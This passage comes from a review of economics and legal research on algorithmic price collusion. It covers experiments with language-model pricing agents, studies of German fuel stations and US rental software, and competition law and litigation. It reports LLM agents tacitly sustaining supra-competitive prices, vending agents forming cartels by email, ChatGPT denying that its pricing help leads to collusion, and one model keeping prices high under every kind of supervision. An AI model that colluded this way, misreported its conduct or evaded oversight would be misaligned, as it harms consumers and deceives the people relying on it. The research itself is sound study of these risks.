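| 70% | 2.37 | 2.63 | Propensity falls |
| 85% | 2.62 | 2.38 | Propensity rises |

At 70% fidelity, the sellers often receive different recommendations, and the one with the high price loses customers. At 85%, when one seller receives a high-price recommendation, a rival usually does too.

If each seller earns 2r when both charge the high price, with r between 1 and 2, high prices can persist only when fidelity is above

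(1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

In the example, r is 1.5, so the threshold is about 79%. Below it, retraining always leads to low prices. At 85% fidelity, the propensity falls to zero if it starts under about 15%. Otherwise it settles near 85%, and both sellers charge the high price in about 61% of rounds. The occasional low prices would make the pattern harder for an investigator to detect. With perfect fidelity, the propensity rises to 100% from any starting point above zero.

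Retraining less often makes high prices more likely if the model starts above the lower cutoff, because larger batches of data average out the bad luck that might push it below. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size at 85% fidelity, starting from a propensity of 50%. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when the model retrained after every round, 70% when it retrained after every 4 rounds, and 100% after every 64.

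The mechanism depends on a mistake in the retraining. A seller in this example earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. High-price recommendations look profitable only because the rival tends to receive them at the same time. The same mistake arose when two simple programs happened to test their prices in the same weeks. A company that compared high and low prices against the same rival price would see the mistake, and a seller that ignored the advice for a few weeks might too.

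The shared preference is also a strong assumption. Separate conversations with a language model do not share a random draw, so the recommendations would move together from round to round only if something else, such as the same market news in both prompts, pushed them the same way. Unlike the agents in the experiments, the sellers in Cao and Hu's model provide no price history. The mechanism also requires the AI company to train on the sellers' results. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of training, so this mechanism cannot explain the high prices they found.

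### Unequal rivals

Two identical agents are the easiest case for high prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when rivals differ. They began with the condition for sustaining a high price and added the possibility that a rival fails to notice undercutting. With C, D and N as before, and m as the probability that the rival notices, a firm keeps the price high only if

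δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + m(C − N)]

With the two shops' numbers, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices and 0.67 if it notices half the time. Both firms must meet their thresholds, so one impatient or poorly informed firm can end the arrangement.

To test this, Keppo and colleagues ran two agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Both agents were 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and shortsighted agents had a discount factor of zero. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

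| Pair | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient and shortsighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two shortsighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

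The result for unequal patience comes from an extreme case in which the shortsighted agent gave no weight to the next period. A real rival is more likely to be slightly less patient, and in this market the threshold is only about 0.39 if undercutting is always noticed. Fish and colleagues found no effect when they told GPT-4, in general terms, to prefer early profits. The result for unequal data is easier to apply, because firms differ in what they know about rivals, and it agrees with Bichler and colleagues' finding about hidden prices. But it is less relevant to online shops, whose prices anyone can look up.

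Differences between rivals lowered prices less for GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues tested in five runs per pairing, than for DeepSeek, whose prices came close to the competitive level. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 36% when the agents differed in patience and to 42% when they differed in data, but the average price was still above the monopoly level in both cases.

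#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tried three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They measured every markup against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, so the last column of the table shows the markups recalculated against that lower price.

| Sellers | Average price | Markup over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Markup over that price |
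|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly what a single owner of all three firms would have charged, though agents might also settle on 2.00 because it is a round number. With five sellers, prices never became stable, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion failed. After 1,000 periods, however, the cheapest of the five still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. Adding sellers clearly helped customers once there were at least four, but by less than the original markups imply.

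Bichler and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution. In one run, four agents that saw all prices all charged the maximum from period 74 on. In another, three such agents had recurring price wars. These were single runs, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

#### Mixed models

In the pairing of a larger and a smaller DeepSeek model, the larger one set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. This is weak evidence about competition between AI companies, because both models got their reasoning training from the same source. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) mixed models from different companies and let sellers send messages. Groups that combined models were not always less prone to collude than groups that used a single model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than GPT-4.1 did, so the choice of models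 affected what buyers paid.

Mixing a language model with a different kind of algorithm seems to disrupt high prices more reliably. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its price in response. Results varied more in the other mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues ran. In one, an agent held its price at the maximum while its rival matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged slightly less. The rival earned 66% of the profit, and customers still paid almost the monopoly price.

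### Telling the agent not to collude

A firm can try to prevent high prices by forbidding collusion in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, without telling the agents how to avoid collusion. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the competitive price was again 1.47.

| Pair | Price without the instruction | Price with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
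| Patient and shortsighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Unequal data | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two shortsighted agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The instruction had a large effect, but it mostly pushed prices too low. At a price of 1.04, each firm would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep such an instruction for long. GPT-5-mini also priced badly without it. Its price of 2.31 was 57% above the competitive price, but each firm would earn only about 7% more profit because so many customers bought nothing. Two shortsighted agents should have charged 1.47, but they charged close to cost. The experiment shows that one sentence can change prices a lot, but it leaves open whether a sentence can bring them to the competitive level.

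Telling an agent to obey the law could have less effect than telling it to avoid collusion, because the law forbids agreements and tacit collusion does not involve one. An agent could obey the law and still charge 1.80. Asking the model about its intentions is no safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

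Supervision during the game has also had mixed results. Regulatory oversight made sellers less likely to collude in the double auctions. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez found that a supervisor's veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, while GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed above it under every kind of supervision they tried.

### From the laboratory to real shops

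The objection that learning takes too long applies much less to language models. Fish and colleagues' runs lasted 300 periods, which is ten months if a shop changes its price once a day, and the models needed no training in the market beforehand.

Other features of the experiments make high prices easier to maintain than in most real markets. Costs and demand rarely change, each firm sells one product, and no new firm can enter when prices rise. The agents usually see their rival's exact price, whereas many real sellers offer private discounts. When both agents use the same model and nearly the same prompt, they also reason in similar ways. Some of these conditions matter less than they seem to, since Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added small random changes in demand or gave one firm a better product. The experiments also leave out some things that would make high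 prices easier to maintain, such as the ability to email a rival, which real agents may have.

Firms have begun to use language models for pricing. Cao and Hu cite a system that recommends prices to sellers on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, and Fish and colleagues mention that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Neither example shows that two competing language models have raised prices in a real market. The newest model in the experiments was GPT-5.6 Terra, which Bichler and colleagues tested in a few single runs. None of the experiments used the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

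## Pricing software in real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually have to infer which firms use an algorithm and what the competitive price would be, both of which they know in an experiment. They also have to rule out other reasons for a price rise. The most thorough studies cover gasoline in Germany and apartment rents in the United States.

### German gas stations

Germany makes gas stations report their price changes to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study AI pricing software, which became widely available to German stations in 2017. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behavior. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team measured how often each station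 changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks.

About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors began to promote the software. A new manager could produce the same pattern at one station, but management changes are unlikely to explain breaks at so many stations in one summer.

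Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest. If traffic on a road is growing, for example, a station there may earn more and also be more willing to invest. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may help pay for new technology and would not base that decision on traffic on one road. The instrument would give a wrong estimate if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as how aggressively all its stations undercut competitors.

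The table shows how margins changed. A margin is the difference between a station's price and its wholesale cost.

| Stations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | About +15% |
| Adopters with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | Almost +40% |

The last figure compares these markets with similar-sized ones where no station adopted the software. Some commentators still quote 28%, which comes from an earlier draft. If a station earned a margin of 10 cents a liter, a 40% increase in that margin would add 4 cents to the pump price.

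In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase, so a station gains little by cutting its price. These immediate cuts could be the kind of punishment the Q-learners seemed to use, or plain price matching. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software firms or gasoline brands.

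Margins rose gradually, after a delay that the 2020 draft estimated at about a year from when a whole market had adopted the software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as a sign that the algorithms were learning. But the stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that rate the million periods that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed would take 114 years. Commercial software starts from historical data, so it may learn much faster. Managers may also have given the software more control as they came to trust it, which would raise margins gradually too.

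Other causes can change these margins by as much. In April 2026 Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon, a rule that *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) analyzes. DICE (2026), an economics institute in Düsseldorf, and the research institute ZEW compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and found that gasoline margins rose by about six cents a liter. If the software had arrived that month, anyone simply comparing margins before and after would have attributed the whole increase to it.

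The German study also doesn't establish whether stations in the same market used the same software. Many stations across Germany adopted a tool from one vendor, a2i Systems (Harrington 2024). High margins might therefore come from separate algorithms that learned to avoid price wars, or from one vendor's software setting prices for competing stations.

### How RealPage's software worked

In the American rental market, the shared vendor is RealPage, a Texas company that sells AI Revenue Management (AIRM, formerly YieldStar) and owns Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024. The company settled in November 2025, before any court had decided whether its software raised rents.

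According to the government, the process began with landlords giving RealPage private data. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that this data covered what tenants paid after discounts, the terms and status of their leases, and each apartment's layout and amenities. A landlord looking at a rival's website would usually see only the advertised rents.

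According to the amended complaint on GovInfo, RealPage then trained AIRM's model on the pooled data, used competitors' private figures to recommend a rent for each floor plan, and used those figures again, including ones on future occupancy, to price individual apartments. LRO relied mainly on information about competitors that landlords entered themselves.

A manager with several apartments coming free in June may choose a small rent increase if she has only her own building's records. Software with data showing that nearby buildings will be almost full then can recommend a larger one. The Justice Department quotes a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitor data might lead to "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day".

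Property managers saw each recommendation on a screen with two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". Accepting took one click. According to *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House Council of Economic Advisers analysis that draws on the government's complaint, managers who rejected an AIRM recommendation had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. RealPage also pushed landlords to turn on automatic acceptance and employed pricing advisors who encouraged managers to follow the recommendations. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of recommended rents, about as often as the hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study copied theirs.

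RealPage (2024) called such claims false and misleading and said its software makes the rental market healthier and more efficient. According to Multifamily Dive, the company said customers have "100% discretion" to reject a recommendation and that it never punishes them for doing so. RealPage also says that it often recommends lower rents and never advises landlords to keep apartments empty, according to Courthouse News.

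Most of this is compatible with the government's account, since a manager can be free to refuse and still rarely refuse. It matters more to renters whose profit the recommended rent maximizes. A building that raises its rent alone loses tenants to its neighbors. If the neighbors raise theirs too, tenants have fewer places to go, and the higher rent is profitable.

### The effect on rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tried to answer this question without access to the software. They had yearly rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which software each management company used and when it started using it.

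Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. From this they calculated each building's markup under two theories, one in which every landlord maximizes its own profit and one in which all users of the same software maximize their joint profit. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost of supplying the apartment. If a theory is right, the unexplained part of that cost should be unrelated to factors that affect markups but not costs. They checked which theory came closer to meeting this condition.

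The assumption that landlords maximized joint profit fitted better for both groups of users between 2009 and 2017. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage's own software and 2.67 for LRO, where anything above 1.96 is significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. This helps to rule out the idea that landlords who buy pricing software are simply greedier, because in that case the same pattern should also have appeared between users of the two products.

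In 2019 the difference between the two markups averaged $25 a month per apartment. Across the about 4.2 million apartments using the software, this comes to about $1.26 billion a year, which Calder-Wang and Kim round up to $1.5 billion. They use "coordination" only to describe rents that fit joint profit maximization. They did not observe any act of coordination and do not say whether the rents broke the law.

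CEA estimated the cost at $70 a month for each affected apartment in 2023, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total. Its method relies on the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. The appendix uses an elasticity of 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for a whole market acting together, and interpolates between them in proportion to the software's market share. In standard theory, the most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity.

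A simplified version treats the two products as one and assumes they cover a quarter of the market. The users' joint elasticity is then 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.08, which raises the markup from 20.9% to 24.5% of the rent. The difference is about $64 on a rent of $1,750, close to CEA's national average.

This calculation assumes that landlords coordinated, and it uses elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. CEA's figure therefore estimates how much coordination would cost, but does not independently confirm that it happened. Both estimates leave out rent increases by landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do.

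Ownership alone would give landlords little power over rents. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Apartment ownership in the ten cities scored below 80, while pricing software in Seattle scored nearly 3,000. The Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

### What a vendor gains from high prices

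A vendor of pricing software earns money from selling the software, not from apartment rents. Harrington argued in a 2022 paper, *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, that this gives the vendor a reason to keep its software from setting high average prices. If every user charges a lot, a firm can do well by declining the software and undercutting them.

But the same paper shows that a vendor will make prices respond too strongly to demand. An invented example with two parking garages shows why. On quiet days, the number of spaces each garage fills is 90 − 10 × its own price + 5 × its rival's price. On busy days, which are equally common, the 90 becomes 210. The garages have no costs, and without software they can't tell in advance which days will be busy. The table compares three tools the vendor could sell.

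| Price on quiet and busy days | Average daily profit if both use the tool | Profit of a garage that refuses it | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $14 (competitive) | $1,160 | $1,000 | $160 |
| $4 and $16 (exaggerated) | $1,180 | $1,000 | $180 |
| $9 and $21 (joint monopoly) | $1,305 | $1,266 | $39 |

The vendor can charge the most for the exaggerated tool. A garage that refuses it has to set one price for all days, so it gains when its rival's average price goes up but not when its rival's price only varies more. The exaggerated and competitive tools both set an average price of $10, but more drivers park on busy days, so the average driver pays $11.80 with the exaggerated tool and $11.60 with the competitive one. This happens without any agreement between the garages, but it depends on their being unable to recognize busy days themselves, because a garage that could would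 undercut the $16 price.

The monopoly tool sells badly to new customers, but two garages that already had it would earn more than they would with either of the other tools. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a vendor could keep existing customers by recommending coordinated prices, because the benefit grows with the number of users. RealPage's customer renewal rate was about 96.5% in 2019. Automatic acceptance of the recommended prices would also help, because it discourages individual users from undercutting the others.

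A vendor can also recommend high prices by mistake. Rents tend to be high when many people want apartments, so someone who analyzes past data naively will conclude that tenants hardly mind paying more. Software built on that conclusion would recommend excessive rents to every landlord who uses it, even though its designers wanted the landlords to compete.

### Online retailers and Amazon's Project Nessie

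Of five large online retailers that Brown and MacKay studied, two could change prices once a week, one once a day and two in any given hour. The faster retailers charged less for the same products, as Brown and MacKay's theory of fast and slow firms predicts. But they may also have lower costs, so the pattern alone does not prove the theory. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, argues that ordinary features of pricing software at retailers such as Amazon and Walmart are enough to raise prices without collusion.

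In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which products other online stores would reprice if Amazon did. If a rival's software always copies Amazon's price for a $20 lamp, for example, Amazon could raise the price to $22, wait for the rival to follow, and keep it there. The FTC says Amazon made more than $1 billion this way and switched the algorithm off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sales, when it expected more public attention.

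Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterizes Nessie. It says the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. Amazon says it used Nessie on a subset of products for a few years and scrapped it because it did not work as intended.

Both accounts start from the fact that stores which copy each other's prices can push them up or down together, but they differ on what Amazon was trying to do. The $1 billion figure is an allegation in a lawsuit, and no independent study has measured Nessie's effect as Assad and colleagues did for gasoline. If the FTC is right, Amazon could push prices up even if its rivals didn't use learning algorithms, as long as their software followed a predictable rule.

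### The airlines' shared fare system

Around 1990, US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned jointly. The company distributed the fares by computer to all the airlines and to travel agents. In 1992 the US government accused the company and eight airlines of using this system to negotiate and coordinate prices.

Airlines could file fare changes in advance. Suppose one airline filed a $50 increase between Chicago and Dallas, starting in two weeks. If its rival filed the same increase, both could let it take effect. Otherwise the first airline could withdraw it without losing any passengers. Airlines could also attach codes and end dates to their fares. The government said airlines used these to link routes, so that one airline would offer to end a discount on its rival's best route if the rival ended a discount elsewhere.

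The airlines settled and gave up most of these practices. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have found other ways to coordinate, though fares also change for many other reasons.

People at the airlines still chose the fares, and the computer only made it easy to propose an increase and see who agreed. Gasoline retailers in Melbourne apparently did something similar. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes economist David Byrne's study of seven years of prices from a data platform that six major retailers shared. Coordination through the platform raised margins by about 30% over the period. RealPage's system went further than both, because the company that held the shared data also recommended the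 prices.

### Whether better forecasting explains the price rises

Pricing software may raise prices because it tracks demand better than people do. A landlord who notices a boom late charges too little for a while, and software corrects this. In a recession, the same software should lower rents sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim tested this explanation by comparing the software's effect on rents in booms and recessions, and by comparing neighborhoods where the same software was more or less common.

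| Situation | Prediction if software tracks demand better | Prediction if users maximize joint profit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, users compared with non-users | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies | Lower rents, fewer vacancies |
| Recovery, users compared with non-users | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
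| More buildings nearby use the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |

The recession result is strong evidence that the software tracked demand better, and renters benefited at the time. In Seattle in 2009, the software, on net, lowered the rents its users charged. By 2019 many more buildings used it, and coordination and better tracking both pushed rents up.

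Higher costs in neighborhoods where the software was popular could explain the last row of the table, though better tracking does not. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also ran the test of markups.

Doane, Froeb and colleagues make the benign case more fully in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. A full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive one, so landlords in a full market have little to gain from coordinating. American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. The researchers use this lack of spare room to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only about 1.5% of rent, far below typical cartel overcharges. They add that better forecasts give landlords less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a tenant who will pay more, and that landlords who can see each other's vacancies may compete harder when vacancies are high.

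The point about full buildings is a persuasive explanation of why the effect is small. If the point about forecasts were right, rents and vacancies would both fall wherever the software spreads, but Calder-Wang and Kim found the opposite across neighborhoods. Doane and colleagues rely on a theoretical model and computer simulations rather than rent data, and two of them have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

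Shared information could also change rents in ways that neither side of the table covers. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method to work out which rents could arise if landlords knew more about the market but each still maximized its own profit in a single round of competition. Rents outside that range would require something more, such as a threat to punish landlords who undercut the others.

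The German gasoline results are the hardest to explain by better forecasting. If better forecasts were the cause, stations with no local rival would also have earned more, as would stations that were the only ones in their market to adopt the software, but neither group did. Earnings rose only when all the stations in a small market had the software, so the increase must have come from how their prices affected one another. The cause could still be synchronized price tests rather than punishment.

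## Competition law when software sets the price

A driver pays the same high price for gasoline whether two stations agreed on it or their software arrived at it separately. Competition law forbids the agreement but usually allows a high price reached without one. Most lawsuits over pricing software therefore depend on whether the firms agreed to anything.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms without a definite agreement knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

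Neither law stops a firm from watching a rival's prices and responding to them. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In 2007 it added that a lawsuit cannot go ahead on parallel conduct alone. The complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, such as messages between competitors or a price rise that would have made no sense unless rivals had promised to follow.

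A firm can't avoid liability for collusion by having a program communicate for it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control, and hold the firm liable for the result. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) expect that prosecutors could readily use emails in which two firms' chatbots agree to raise prices. The vending agents that formed cartels by email would have left this kind of evidence.

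### Software that carries out an agreement

Cases are easiest when people made the agreement and software only carried it out. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), prosecutors charged David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices between September 2013 and January 2014. The sellers in the agreement had adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins had written code that made his company's software follow it. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

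In a similar British case, two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and set their repricing software accordingly. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Trod £163,371. GB eye had reported the cartel and paid nothing. In both countries the software made the agreement easier to keep, but investigators could prove the case from what people had said and done.

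### One vendor for many competitors

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that serves them all, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The competitors may never communicate with each other, so a court has to decide whether using the same company amounts to an agreement.

The EU's leading case concerns Eturas, which ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In August 2009, Eturas sent the agencies a message through the system about limiting online discounts to 3%. The system then automatically cut larger discounts to 3%, although agencies could take extra steps to restore them. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

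In January 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court may presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew about Eturas's message limiting discounts. Sending the message does not by itself prove that the agency knew about it. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it publicly objected, reported the limit to the authorities or consistently gave discounts above the limit. A firm can therefore join a cartel by staying silent if it knows how the shared software affects everyone's prices.

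American courts have focused more on what data the software shares. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court, the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels conspired with one another. They argued only that the licenses, taken together, restrained trade. The court rejected that argument in August 2025. Each hotel could still set its own prices, and the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

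Renters made a stronger allegation against Yardi, a RealPage competitor. They said that landlords had given Yardi confidential data knowing that other landlords were doing the same, and had let its software recommend rents. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that this could be price-fixing that is illegal per se, so the renters would not have to prove harm to competition. A year earlier, the judge in the renters' case against RealPage had chosen the more demanding "rule of reason", under which a court weighs a practice's harms against its benefits. In 2025 a California state court ruled for Yardi in a similar suit because the renters could not show that its software used other clients' confidential data.

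Courts have good reason to look for private data because it leaves records, but a vendor can raise prices without it. The exaggerated tool for the two parking garages used no private data from either garage, and drivers still paid more on average.

### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three claims against RealPage: that landlords unlawfully agreed to share private data through its software, that they agreed to use the software to align their prices, and that RealPage used the pooled data to monopolize the market for such software. As evidence for the second claim, the department cited the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships", which it said RealPage and landlords used to explain how the software would move rents.

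The settlement changes how the software works in some detail.

| Practice in the complaint | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents from competitors' private data | Only the owner's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on competitors' current leases | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Learning from private data about local markets | Existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller, and new models may not distinguish regions at all |
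| Refusing to go below a price floor but allowing rents above a ceiling | Equal room in both directions, with limits that each landlord sets |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord must set the conditions, and RealPage may not reward acceptance |
| Meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |

Most leases last a year, so the settlement treats lease data as inactive after 16 months. In October 2026, for example, RealPage could train a model on a lease signed in June 2025. To help new buildings, the settlement makes an exception when an owner has no building with two years of suitable records. RealPage may then use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but it may not give the same outside data to competing owners in one area. A monitor will check compliance for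 three years, and the government can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

Rico (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. One of the company's lawyers said the decree would "bless" the legality of its product changes, according to The Real Deal (2025). Critics objected to the decree because they also read it as approving those changes. One told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

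Experiments partly support the critics, because Q-learners and language models reached high prices using only public information. But a landlord who sees only advertised rents knows less about discounts and vacancies, and Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, so they can't show how the new rules have affected rents.

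A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, but it binds only RealPage and the Justice Department. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over. The states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

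Several landlords have settled too. The judge approved a federal settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments, and the company also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines sensitive information broadly, including discounts, the number of people who visit a building and lease expiration dates.

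A Tennessee court ended the renters' class action in October 2026 by approving settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover rent paid between October 2018 and November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies that the software cost renters $1.26 billion in 2019. If it cost them that much in each year covered, the total would be about $9 billion, and the settlements would return roughly 4% of it before legal fees. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. No court has decided whether RealPage's software broke the law, so the settlements bind only the parties and set no precedent for other vendors.

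### The case against Amazon

The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon relies on the law against monopolization and on the FTC's power to stop "unfair methods of competition", which it used to challenge Project Nessie. The case does not depend on an agreement between competitors.

Most of the case concerns Amazon's treatment of the sellers on its site. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon's system has checked for lower prices elsewhere and, when it has found one, removed the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the main route to a sale. Sellers who fear losing the Buy Box have a reason to raise their prices on other sites. The FTC and the states say this costs American consumers more than $11 billion a year (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026). Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

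Legal claims over Nessie have had mixed results. One failed because the judge found nothing "unconscionable" in a project that matched rivals' price increases and nothing deceptive about keeping it secret, according to a Law360 case digest. The judge did not decide in that ruling whether Nessie was an unfair method of competition.

Judge John Chun will hear the case without a jury and has scheduled the trial for March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that in the fall of 2026 Amazon and the FTC were arguing over whether to keep that date, because a California judge had called the January start of the state's own case against Amazon unrealistic. Both sides filed their last major pretrial answers on November 25, and Chun still has to decide which claims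 and expert witnesses the trial will include.

### New laws on shared pricing software

California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" a price or commercial term. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, or coercing someone else into adopting its recommendations.

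Its change to court procedure may matter more. A complaint under California's competition law now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". More cases should therefore reach the stage at which plaintiffs can demand internal documents and code, though plaintiffs still have to prove a conspiracy to win.

New York went further, but only for housing. Since December 2025, landlords there may not set rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The state must prove that landlords acted knowingly or with reckless disregard, but not that they talked to one another. The definition covers public as well as private data, so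 it includes the practices that worried critics of the RealPage settlement. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts free speech. Connecticut passed a narrower ban that month, aimed at software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, and San Francisco adopted a similar local rule in 2024.

All these laws are about software that competitors share. California's definition might cover two shops that each give the other's prices to the same language model, but they would break the law only if they also conspired or coerced someone. The new rules don't cover two shops that use different software.

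### Whether software deserves stricter treatment than people

No court has clearly established that firms are liable when their separate systems learn to keep prices high. One view is that they shouldn't be, because a gas station owner can legally match the price across the street, and a ban on software that does the same would hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult, unstable and hard to prove among people, not because it is harmless. If software makes it easy and stable, that justification no longer holds. Courts have also lacked a workable remedy, since they cannot order a manager to forget a rival's price. They can, however, order a firm to remove a rule from its software.

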